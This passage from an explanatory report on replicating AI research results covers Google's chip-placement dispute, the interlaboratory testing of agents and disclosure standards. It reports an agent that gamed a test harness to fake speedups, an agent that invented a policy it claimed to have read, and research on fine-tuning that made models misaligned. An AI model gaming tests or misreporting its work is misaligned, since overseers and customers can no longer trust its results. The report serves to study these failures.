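The replication is worth paying for even though it would wrongly reject a fifth of the good methods. But if a bad method would cost the company only €0.5 million, adopting the method immediately would give an expected gain of €7.7 million, compared with about €5.4 million after a replication. The two choices have the same expected gain when a bad method would cost about €4.6 million. Several companies considering the same method could also share the cost of one replication, which would make it worthwhile even when a bad method would cost each of them less.

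Delay is a more serious problem in AI than in many fields, because a replication that takes a year may confirm that a method improved models nobody uses any more. Having teams work in parallel helps, as it did at CERN. An AI laboratory could give another team the method before announcing anything and agree on a day for both teams to publish. It could also publish the method straight away and hold back only the claim that it works.

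### Secret methods and withdrawn models

A company that keeps its training method secret can still let outsiders test its new agent against another, which would check the claim that the new agent is better. Outsiders can't independently replicate a method they don't know. They could repeat the training on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, but they would probably use the company's code and data, so the replication wouldn't be fully independent. The fair solution is for the company to claim only that its new agent did better. Other developers lose little from this, since they can't use a secret method anyway.

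Even when a published system's code is available, others often lack what they need to check its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and excludes most commercial training methods.

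A developer may also withdraw a model a few months after release, which makes any result that depended on it impossible to repeat exactly. If the laboratory keeps its agents and full transcripts, others can at least regrade the old attempts. If the claim is about a training method, another team can try the method on a different model. When none of this is possible, the result may well be correct, but it should stay provisional.

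### Warnings of danger

If the laboratory finds in a single test that its new agent sometimes deletes customers' files, it would be irresponsible to wait a year for another team to confirm this. If a pause costs €1 million and the deletions could cost €50 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability that the danger is real is above 2%. This threshold is far below the 40% for a selective success, and below the 12% that remains after a failed replication.

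The laboratory should therefore warn its customers at once and tell them that the finding comes from one test. If the details would help an attacker, the laboratory can send them privately to the people who can fix the problem and to a second team that can check the finding. Replication is still useful after the warning, because a false alarm can keep a helpful agent out of use for a long time.

This exception does not extend to claims of success, such as "Our agent doesn't delete files." A customer who believes that claim when it is false may suffer serious harm, so the laboratory should have to meet a higher standard for it than for the warning.

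### Results that nobody needs to replicate

Some results can be checked directly. If an agent finds the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them to check. Whether the answer is right doesn't depend on how many attempts the agent made, which company paid for the work or what choices its developers made.

Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Ding and colleagues rank it among the strongest checks available for AI research, because it doesn't rely on the agent's opinion of its own work. A second mathematician doesn't have to rediscover the theorem, but someone does have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. In VVUQ terms, the proof assistant handles verification,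 while a small but important piece of validation still has to be done by people.

Other results look as if anyone could check them, but checking them depends on a measurement. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new materials, and Ding and colleagues describe how later scrutiny focused on whether the lab had identified them correctly. A physical sample shows that the robot made something, but chemists still need a reliable way to tell what it is.

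The laboratory's case contains both kinds of claim. If its agent repairs one famous bug, programmers can settle the claim by inspecting the repair. The claim that a training method raises the success rate by three percentage points is about an average over many agents, most of which nobody has trained yet. Examining one agent can't prove it, so it needs replication.

### A strict rule or a graded one?

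A strict rule would bar a laboratory from claiming success until an independent team has replicated the result. This simple rule gives the laboratory a strong reason to help outsiders, but it would also block urgent warnings, add nothing to a machine-checked proof, and favour companies that can afford a second round of training.

A graded rule lets the laboratory publish early but ties what it may say to the evidence it has. For a claim about a training method, the grades might look like this:

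| Evidence | What the laboratory may say | A decision it could support |
|---|---|---|
| One training run and one test run per method | "We saw a three-point gain once" | Study the method further |
| Repeated training and testing under a plan fixed in advance | "The method worked in our laboratory; nobody else has tried it" | Use it internally where mistakes are cheap |
| Reproduction by outsiders with the laboratory's materials | "Others got this result with our code and grader" | Small trials by other developers |
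| Independent replication with separate code, data and grader | "The method produces better agents for this kind of task" | Expensive or widespread adoption |

NASA and ASME already grade evidence in a similar way, by how much a decision depends on a simulation and how bad a mistake would be. The FDA's draft shows that higher stakes don't always require more evidence. For a fatal disease with no treatment, the agency may accept more uncertainty, because patients would die if it rejected a drug that works. The standard should rise with the harm from acting on a false success and fall with the harm from waiting, which is small for most training methods.

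Laboratories can't replicate everything, so someone has to choose which results to test. Liu and colleagues suggest using prediction markets, in which researchers bet on which results will hold up. In four projects covering 104 studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences, these markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. Since roughly 40–60% of results replicated in those fields, guessing would have been right about half the time or slightly more. The markets are accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but not to replace replication. AI researchers might be better or worse at predicting results in their own field. Traders could also try to influence which results get tested, so the selection should include some randomness.

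One weakness of a graded rule is that exceptions can become normal. By Kaplan's count, a single study had become the most common basis for approving a new drug nine years before the FDA announced that one trial would be the default. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Journalists and customers also tend to drop labels such as "provisional" when they repeat a number.

The graded rule still seems better for AI agents, provided it forbids stating as a general fact that a training method produces better agents before an independent team has found the same. Until then, the invented laboratory could write that its new agent solved 170 tasks and its old one 155, from one training run each, and that no other laboratory has repeated the comparison. Putting all of that in one sentence makes the result harder to quote without the warning.

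## What happened when outsiders repeated AI results?

One of the longest public disputes over repeating an AI result is about an agent Google trained to lay out computer chips. An outside team could not match Google's claims, and Google blamed the team's settings. The team then repeated its work with most of those settings changed, which helps show whether Google's claims were mistaken or the results differed because the team had run the agent differently.

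### Google's chip-placement agent

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Each block has some large components called macros, mostly memory, and far more small logic gates. Designers must place the macros so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time, which can take months. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that an agent could do this in under six hours, with layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human designers.

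The agent places the macros one at a time on a grid. A simpler program then places the gates approximately, and the agent receives the reward

R = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

Congestion is how crowded the wiring is, density is how tightly the components are packed, and λ and γ are fixed weights. Design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout properly, so the agent learns from this quick substitute, or proxy, which doesn't measure power or timing.

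Before working on a new block, the agent trained for 48 hours on up to 20 others, a stage called pre-training. The six hours cover only the further training on the new block. Leaving out pre-training is reasonable if designers reuse the pre-trained agent many times.

The main results came from five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip. The agent's worst timing violation was smaller than the human designers' on all five blocks, but its total timing violation was larger on three. Its wires were shorter than theirs on three blocks. These results are good but more mixed than the paper's summary suggests.

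### What could outsiders check?

Google released code for the method in January 2022 but kept the TPU blocks secret. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the published comparison and had to test the agent on other chips. Google released the program that places the gates and the code that calculates the reward only as compiled files, which people can run but not read.

Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, was one of the paper's peer reviewers. Nature then asked him for a commentary, in which he invited others to replicate the work, as he explains in *For the Record*. He and his colleagues tried to replicate it themselves in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), working out what the compiled files did and writing their own versions. When Kahng presented the study, he said that Google still hadn't released all the code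 and data needed to confirm its results, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM.

The San Diego team found that human experts usually beat the agent. In September 2023, Nature warned readers that the paper's performance claims were in question and said its editors were investigating. The next day, the journal retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023).

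### The dispute over pre-training and computing power

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego team had not run the method published in *Nature*. The team had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and her colleagues compared to testing the Go-playing program AlphaGo before it had seen a game of Go. On Ariane, an open-source processor, an agent without pre-training had needed 48 hours to come close to the result a pre-trained agent reached in six.

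They also objected that the team had used 8 GPUs (the chips that do the training) instead of 16, and 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512. In four of the six tests, published training curves showed that the agent was still improving or had gone wrong when training stopped. The test chips used older manufacturing technologies, for which the proxy might need different weights.

The pre-training objection was serious because the Nature paper had presented learning from earlier chips as a main advantage of the method. However, the San Diego team had some reason to skip pre-training. According to the documentation that came with Google's code, training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than the paper's pre-trained ones on Ariane. The team also said the code lacked scripts for pre-training, while Goldie and colleagues replied that pre-training only meant running the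 code on several chips.

Because the 2023 study ran the agent without pre-training and with less computing power, its poor results on these chips couldn't show whether Google's claim was wrong.

### The second attempt

In September 2024, Google named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*). The San Diego team tested this version in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

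| Setting | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Up to 20 blocks | None | Google's released version, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training rounds | Up to six hours' worth | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The team still used half as many GPUs as the Nature paper. It defended this by citing a later paper in which Google researchers recommended an 8-GPU setup and indicated that extra collecting processes mainly save time.

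The San Diego team also checked that it was running the agent correctly by comparing its results with Google's published proxy cost of 0.787 for Ariane in 7 nm technology (lower is better). The team got 0.772 when it trained the agent from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained version. Both scores were slightly better than Google's, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the agent's other results.

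The main comparison used three chip designs in each of three technologies, making nine cases. One competitor was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds. The team had improved its version by regularly copying the best layouts and continuing from those. Annealing produced shorter wires than the pre-trained agent in seven cases and a better proxy cost in six. A commercial tool from Cadence produced shorter wires than the agent in all nine.

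These are the results for BlackParrot, a design with 220 macros, in 7 nm technology:

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained from scratch | 11.4 | 2,044 | 56 |
| Agent pre-trained by Google | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Human expert | 6.5 | 357 | under 12 |
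| Cadence's tool | 6.1 | 240 | 0.7 |

Pre-training mattered, as Google had said. It shortened the agent's wires here by 22% and allowed the agent to learn a layout with 532 macros on which training from scratch had failed. But on that layout, annealing produced wires 12% shorter than the agent's and took 10 hours instead of 189.

BlackParrot is one of the agent's weaker designs. On MemPool Group in 45 nm technology, the agent's wires were slightly shorter than those from annealing (112 metres against 115). On Ariane in 7 nm, the agent's wires were 14% shorter than the human expert's.

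Some of the differences could be due to chance. Even with the same seed, machine and settings, the agent learned in some runs but not in others. When the team trained it from scratch nine times on Ariane in 7 nm, the total timing violation ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The agent had better total timing than annealing in more than half of the nine main cases, but with so much variation, a single layout per method is weak evidence of which method has better timing.

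Wire length varied much less. The nine layouts averaged 1.008 metres with a standard deviation of 0.015, while ten layouts from annealing averaged 0.898 with a standard deviation of 0.005. That gap is about 20 times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

The proxy may be part of the problem. Among 30 of the agent's better layouts, proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total timing (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 study because it left out the worse layouts, which does tend to lower a correlation. The proxy may therefore still be useful for rejecting bad layouts, but it seems to be a poor guide for choosing among good ones.

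In the second attempt, the critics also corrected one of their own findings. In 2023, they had reported that starting positions supplied by a commercial tool shortened the agent's wires by up to 10%. They didn't find this effect in the updated study, and Google had found no such benefit in its own test.

### Where does the dispute stand?

Google has other evidence that outsiders can't fully examine. According to Goldie and colleagues, a separate Google team replicated the Nature results, first with the original code and then with its own implementation. Reimplementing the method is a stronger test than rerunning the code, but both teams worked for the same company. In a blind internal comparison on 20 TPU blocks, experts preferred the agent's layouts to one commercial tool's by 13 to 4 and to another's by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The tools' licences prevent Google from publishing a full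 comparison.

Google has also used the agent's layouts in three generations of TPU, including 25 in the Trillium chip. This is good evidence that the layouts work and that Google's engineers find them useful, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse.

Other researchers inside Google had found, in an unpublished study called "Stronger Baselines", that well-implemented annealing beat the agent. Google declined to publish it after an internal committee decided that the experiments didn't support the study's conclusions. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) combined that study with the San Diego team's 2023 results and argued that they undermined the Nature paper. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov had co-written "Stronger Baselines" and didn't disclose it. ACM, which published Markov's article, has since added a notice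 that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

The outside team has competing interests too, since Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the tools that Google claimed to beat. This is a reason to prefer evidence that others can rerun. Several outsiders, including a reviewer of the updated study, have independently replicated the team's annealing results.

A former Google researcher alleged in a lawsuit that the company's claims were fraudulent, which the paper's authors deny. The layout comparisons can't show whether there was fraud, because an honest team can also choose weak competitors or a test that happens to suit its method.

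Nature removed its warning in September 2024 and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". The updated San Diego study came too late to affect that decision. As of November 2025, the study's authors knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for results on public tests but received none.

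The outside evidence now counts strongly against the general claim that this agent beats the best older methods, but it doesn't show that the five original comparisons were wrong. The agent may do better on TPU blocks, which resemble those it was trained on, or the methods it was compared with in 2021 may have been weaker than they could have been. The main San Diego study also left out a newer gate-placement program that Google now recommends, because the team wanted to test the 2021 method. Google could resolve much of this by publishing its own results on the public designs.

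### Sakana AI's faster programs

The chip dispute has lasted for years, but outsiders found a serious error in a result from the Japanese company Sakana AI within days. In February 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes GPU programs. The company reported that these programs ran many common operations 10 to 100 times faster.

Sakana had published the programs, so anyone with a suitable GPU could time them. Users soon found that some of the reported gains were impossible. One program, listed as about 150 times faster than the standard version, was about three times slower when it did the calculation properly.

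The agent had found a flaw in the test harness. The harness calculated the correct answer to check the program's output, and this answer could remain in the GPU's memory. A program could then skip some of the work and still appear to return the right result. Sakana acknowledged the problem, said its agent had found a way to cheat, and revised its claims. It later published a more robust test for such programs.

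This was an error in verification, because an incomplete calculation doesn't count as a faster one under any reasonable choice of settings. Sakana could have caught it by filling the output memory with wrong values before each test. The size of the gains should also have raised suspicion, because a GPU can do only so many calculations per second.

### Two scores for o3

Two scores can differ without either being wrong. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which had created the test, ran the publicly released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

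Some people accused OpenAI of exaggerating, but there were at least three differences between the evaluations:

- OpenAI had let the model use far more computing power on each problem, and may have used a better scaffold.
- OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.
- The released o3 was a different version from the one that OpenAI had tested in December.

Luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole 15-point gap. If the two sets were unrelated samples of equally difficult problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points. The other differences could explain the gap, but Epoch AI couldn't measure their separate effects without access to OpenAI's original model and setup.

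OpenAI had said that its 25% score on FrontierMath came from a setting with heavy computing, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch AI's. The 25% may therefore have been correct for that model and setting. The mistake was to treat it as a guide to what customers would get from the released model. An outside test was more valuable because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems.

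### A strange result that held up

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a small amount of training on a narrow task could make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

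The original researchers tested whether the insecure code alone caused the misalignment. When the training examples included a legitimate reason for the code, such as a computer security class, the model didn't become misaligned in this way, so the code's apparent purpose also mattered.

Other groups soon found the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in three families of openly available models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Their misaligned models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for the earlier open model, so the bad answers were harder to dismiss as signs of a broken model.

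Researchers at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found the effect after reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. They also identified a pattern of internal activity that helped control it, which they called a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour.

These studies raised confidence in the original finding and showed that it didn't depend on insecure code or on one company's model. They also made the effect practical for small laboratories to study and suggested a way to detect and reverse it. They don't establish a single rate of misalignment, because the rate varies with the model, training data and questions. Turner and colleagues used the original study's questions and a similar AI grader, so their work was less independent in measuring misalignment than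 in producing it.

### How often do attempts succeed?

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often AI results hold up, because people are more likely to check results that are surprising or important. A few researchers have tried to measure the rate.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods in 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He avoided looking at the authors' code, so this was closer to independent replication than to reproduction. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. His success rate did not clearly depend on whether the authors had released their code, but it was much higher when they answered his questions.

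Raff's figure is now mainly of historical interest, since none of the papers involved agents built on today's language models. He also chose the papers over the years because they interested him or were useful for his work, so they weren't a random sample. Another researcher might have had more or less success with the same papers.

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) began with 86 papers about language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. They selected the 18 that used OpenAI's models and had published materials, but only five of these were fit to run. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, although two seemed partly reproducible.

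Five studies are too few to show that the success rate for AI research is 0%. If 45% of such studies were fully reproducible, five chosen at random would still all fail about 5% of the time. The selection could also bias the result in either direction. Researchers who publish their materials may be more careful than others, but studies of commercial models are especially hard to repeat because companies change and withdraw the models.

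These rates also don't show what share of published findings is false, because an attempt may fail when instructions are missing or the outsider makes a mistake. Suppose that 90 of 100 papers are correct, and an outsider repeats 70% of the correct ones and none of the others. The success rate is 63%, close to Raff's, but only 10% of the papers are false. If the outsider could repeat 97% of the correct papers, the same success rate would mean that about 35% of the papers were false.

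Missing information seems to be a common cause of failed reproductions. Liu and colleagues quote a National Academies report which found that several systematic efforts to reproduce computational results, across a variety of fields, had failed more than half the time, mainly because there was too little detail about data, code and the order of the steps. A high failure rate is a problem even if most findings are true, because readers can't tell which ones to rely on.

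### What kinds of fault do outsiders find?

Outsiders seem to be best at finding faults that are easy to test for. Anyone could time Sakana's programs, and one impossible result was enough to expose the fault in the harness. Outsiders also have less reason to protect a new method from strong competition. The San Diego team spent years improving simulated annealing, which the developers of a rival method had little incentive to do.

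Differences in settings are easy to notice but hard to explain without the original materials. Epoch AI saw that o3's score had fallen by 15 points but could not tell how much of the fall came from the model, the problems or the computing power. Google moved the chip dispute forward by releasing a pre-trained agent, which let outsiders test one of the company's explanations directly.

Outsiders have a much harder time detecting luck in training, because they may have to train many agents. None of these cases began with an outside team showing that a lucky training run had produced a false gain, and Sahu and Pandey caught the errors in their web-agent research themselves. Outside examples may therefore be scarce more because checking takes so much work than because lucky runs rarely mislead people.

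Suppose a second team repeats the invented laboratory's work and finds that agents trained by either method solve 31% of the tasks. The team could first run the laboratory's original agents in its own test harness. If the new agent again scores about three points more than the old one over several runs, the harness probably didn't cause the disagreement. The teams should then compare their training data and settings, and train more agents by both methods to see whether the original gain was luck.

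## How can several laboratories test the same agent?

When a second team repeats a published test and gets a different result, the two teams may spend months working out why. A joint study makes differences easier to explain because the laboratories agree beforehand on what to keep the same and what to vary.

If the invented laboratory and three others want to check its three-point gain, they could start by testing the two existing agents, which takes far fewer resources than training new ones.

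### Planning a joint study

The laboratories begin by writing down the claim that the new agent completes more software repairs than the old one. They also agree on a rule for accepting it, such as requiring the whole 95% interval for the average gain across the four laboratories to be above zero. The rule should cover attempts that crash or run out of time, because leaving these out can raise a score.

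Next, the laboratories freeze the agents. Every laboratory uses the same versions of both models and the same scaffold, with the same limits on steps, tokens and time. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the laboratories need a version that the developer has promised not to change during the study. Each laboratory then builds its own test environment and grader from a written specification, so that a fault in one laboratory's setup isn't repeated in the other three.

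All the laboratories should use some of the same tasks so that they can compare results task by task. Each laboratory could also collect 100 recent repairs and keep them private until the runs are over. If an agent does well on the shared tasks and much worse on similar private ones, it may have seen the shared tasks in training.

The laboratories run the agents separately and all submit their results on the same day. A team that already knew the others' scores might search for mistakes only when its own score differed, and stop searching once the scores agreed.

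The laboratories then exchange full transcripts and regrade samples of each other's attempts. If two graders disagree about the same attempt, at least part of the difference comes from grading. If they agree, the difference more likely comes from how the agents ran. Transcripts also show behaviour that a score can hide. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that got an error when it tried to open a company's data-sharing policy. The agent claimed to have read the policy, invented one and followed it.

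If two laboratories' results still differ, they can look for the cause by swapping one part at a time, such as the environment or the grader, and rerunning the tasks on which they disagreed.

This study would test only the two existing agents. To test the training method, the laboratories would have to train new agents by both methods. Detecting a three-point gain might require 88 new agents, or about 22 per laboratory if they shared the work equally.

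### How far apart can two laboratories' results be?

ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, splits the variation in such a study into two parts:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within one laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation between laboratories, and s_R is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories. The standard calls s_R the reproducibility standard deviation, using "reproducibility" in the measurement-science sense.

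Suppose each of the four laboratories runs the new agent three times, and their average scores are 30%, 32%, 35% and 37%. Within each laboratory, the runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variance of the four averages is 9.67, but luck within the laboratories accounts for 1.5²/3 = 0.75 of this. The rest is the variance between laboratories:

s_L² = 9.67 − 0.75 = 8.92

so s_L is about 3 points, and

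s_R = √(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.4 points

About 95% of the time, two single results from different laboratories will differ by less than about 9.4 points (1.96 × √2 × s_R, or about 2.8 s_R). One laboratory could report 34% and another 25% for the same agent without either having made an unusual mistake. Two runs in the same laboratory would rarely differ by more than 4.2 points.

Extra runs hardly help with this problem. If each laboratory averaged ten runs, two averages could still differ by about 8.5 points, because repeating a test doesn't remove whatever makes one laboratory's setup harder than another's. Four laboratories also give only a rough estimate of s_L, and with these results the true value could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 12 points.

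The claim is about the difference between two agents. A laboratory with a strict grader will probably be strict with both, so each laboratory should test both agents and calculate the gain from its own results. If each laboratory affected both agents' scores equally, three runs per agent in each of the four laboratories would measure the average gain to within about 1.2 points.

Differences between laboratories' setups may not cancel when two agents are compared, because a setup can suit one agent better than the other. If the true gain varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin would grow to about 3.7 points, and an average gain of 3 points would no longer meet the acceptance rule. The laboratories would learn more by recruiting other laboratories than by running more tests themselves.

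### The international exercise of 2025

In 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held its third joint testing exercise, which focused on agents. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents and cared less about the scores.

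Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran the main tests itself, giving two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with one run per language. Other participants translated tasks and judged the transcripts. One agent behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14–35%.

The participants also tried two AI models as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. In one task, for example, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts. The annotators recognised the request as malicious, but the AI judges classed it as harmless. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other. Some tasks raised questions with no obvious answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

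Local knowledge helped to interpret the results. Both agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in files or websites better in Farsi than in English. Because the agents' tools failed much more often in Farsi, Canada's team suspected that the agents were simply worse at following Farsi instructions. If so, the agents could become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

The UK led the cybersecurity part, working with Australia and the EU's AI Office. They tested two open models on 40 difficult hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 from Intercode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings. Dividing the work this way was efficient, but the exercise wasn't designed to estimate how much results vary between laboratories.

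Reading the transcripts exposed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task told agents to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. Another task required a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

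The exercise's report also contains a mistake that a check against the logs could have caught. In its statistical analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and had no effect on Model F, but its conclusions state the opposite. UK AISI's summary of the exercise, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the version in the conclusions. The analysis is probably right, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. In a joint study, someone who did not write the conclusions should recalculate the main ones from the raw results.

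### Korea and Singapore test the same agents

The AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore have since come closer to an interlaboratory study. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as preparing for a new employee or arranging a refund. Both institutes ran the same agents on the same tasks, but each built its own test software.

In the first round, reported in January 2026, the best agent completed a task correctly and safely in 39.4% of Singapore's runs and 8.2% of Korea's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute attributes the gap to differences in setup and scaffolding. Both institutes still ranked the three agents in the same order.

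*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round with 12 tasks, six designed by each institute. Each institute ran three agents ten times on every task. The table shows how many runs out of 60 were fully correct and safe.

| Tasks | Agent | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
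| Designed by Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Designed by Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| Designed by Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| Designed by Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Designed by Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

Five of the six pairs are very close. The exception is agent B's result on Singapore's tasks, which was 58.3% in one laboratory and 35.0% in the other. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 100 comparisons, so the setups probably made a difference. Agent B handled data safely in almost every run at both laboratories, so nearly all of the gap came from how often it did the work correctly.

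The published percentages make the results on Korea's tasks look less similar than they were. Singapore stopped 17 of its 180 runs on those tasks at its limit of 60 steps, and the institutes left unfinished runs out of the success rates. Agent B succeeded in 20 of Singapore's runs and 19 of Korea's, but the published rates were 36.4% (20 of 55) and 31.7% (19 of 60). Korea set its limit at 150 messages instead, and one step can contain several messages.

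Better coordination may not be the only reason the institutes agreed more closely in the second round, because they had also changed the tasks and at least one of the three models. The two sets of results weren't fully independent, since both institutes used the same scoring criteria and had the same AI model play the user and judge the transcripts. In the first round, people who checked a tenth of the runs disagreed with the AI judge on 18% of safety scores at each institute.

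### Other ways to test someone else's agent

Most outside tests involve only one laboratory. Four well-known arrangements differ mainly in who runs the test and who controls the tasks.

| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange in 2025 | Each company tests the other's models | A rival has little reason to overlook faults | The companies used different tests |
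| Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard | One university team | All models run in the same software | A fault in the software can affect every score |
| ARC Prize verification | The foundation that makes the test | Developers can't simply report their own scores | One organisation controls both the test and its setup |
| NIST's blind-data programme | A government agency | Developers can't train on the tasks | Developers can choose not to take part |

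OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. In one of OpenAI's factual accuracy tests, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A developer that penalises mistakes heavily could rank the models differently from one that wants an answer every time. Testing by a rival is useful partly because it applies another company's idea of good behaviour.

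In 2025, the Princeton team reported 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine tests, which cost about $40,000. Giving models more computing power for reasoning lowered their accuracy in most of the comparisons, so an evaluator can't assume that the most expensive setting will produce an agent's best results.

The test setup can also change which model ranks first. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar games, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Fable therefore leads when both models use the standard setup, but Astra leads if its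 score from the adapted setup is used instead.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapted one shows what Astra can do with suitable support. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws a similar distinction. It advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way, but to decide whether to give every model the same prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. A joint study could test each agent both ways and report the two scores separately.

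### What must a laboratory disclose?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the label on one scaffold had since come to refer to a different version.

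They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent tests and four older tests that don't involve agents. An auditor scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the test, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older papers 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents.

None fully specified the test environment either. Some gave a tag, which is a label that someone can later attach to different software. A digest is safer because it is a value calculated from the software's contents, so even a small change produces a different digest.

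One person scored all 12 papers in a single pass, and a second reader could reasonably have changed several scores. Most of the papers introduce well-known older tests, so they don't show how well developers report results today. The agent papers' average is lower because of categories other than the harness score, especially cost and the description of the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness score, which doesn't apply to the older tests, pulled the agent papers' average down, but without it the average would fall slightly, to 0.36.

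ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for Canada's industry ministry, covers more than the technical setup. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, its uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Combining the two lists, the invented laboratory would need to disclose at least the following:

| Subject | What another laboratory needs to know |
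|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim, the acceptance rule and the context of use |
| Test | Its version, the exact list of 500 tasks and the version of the grader |
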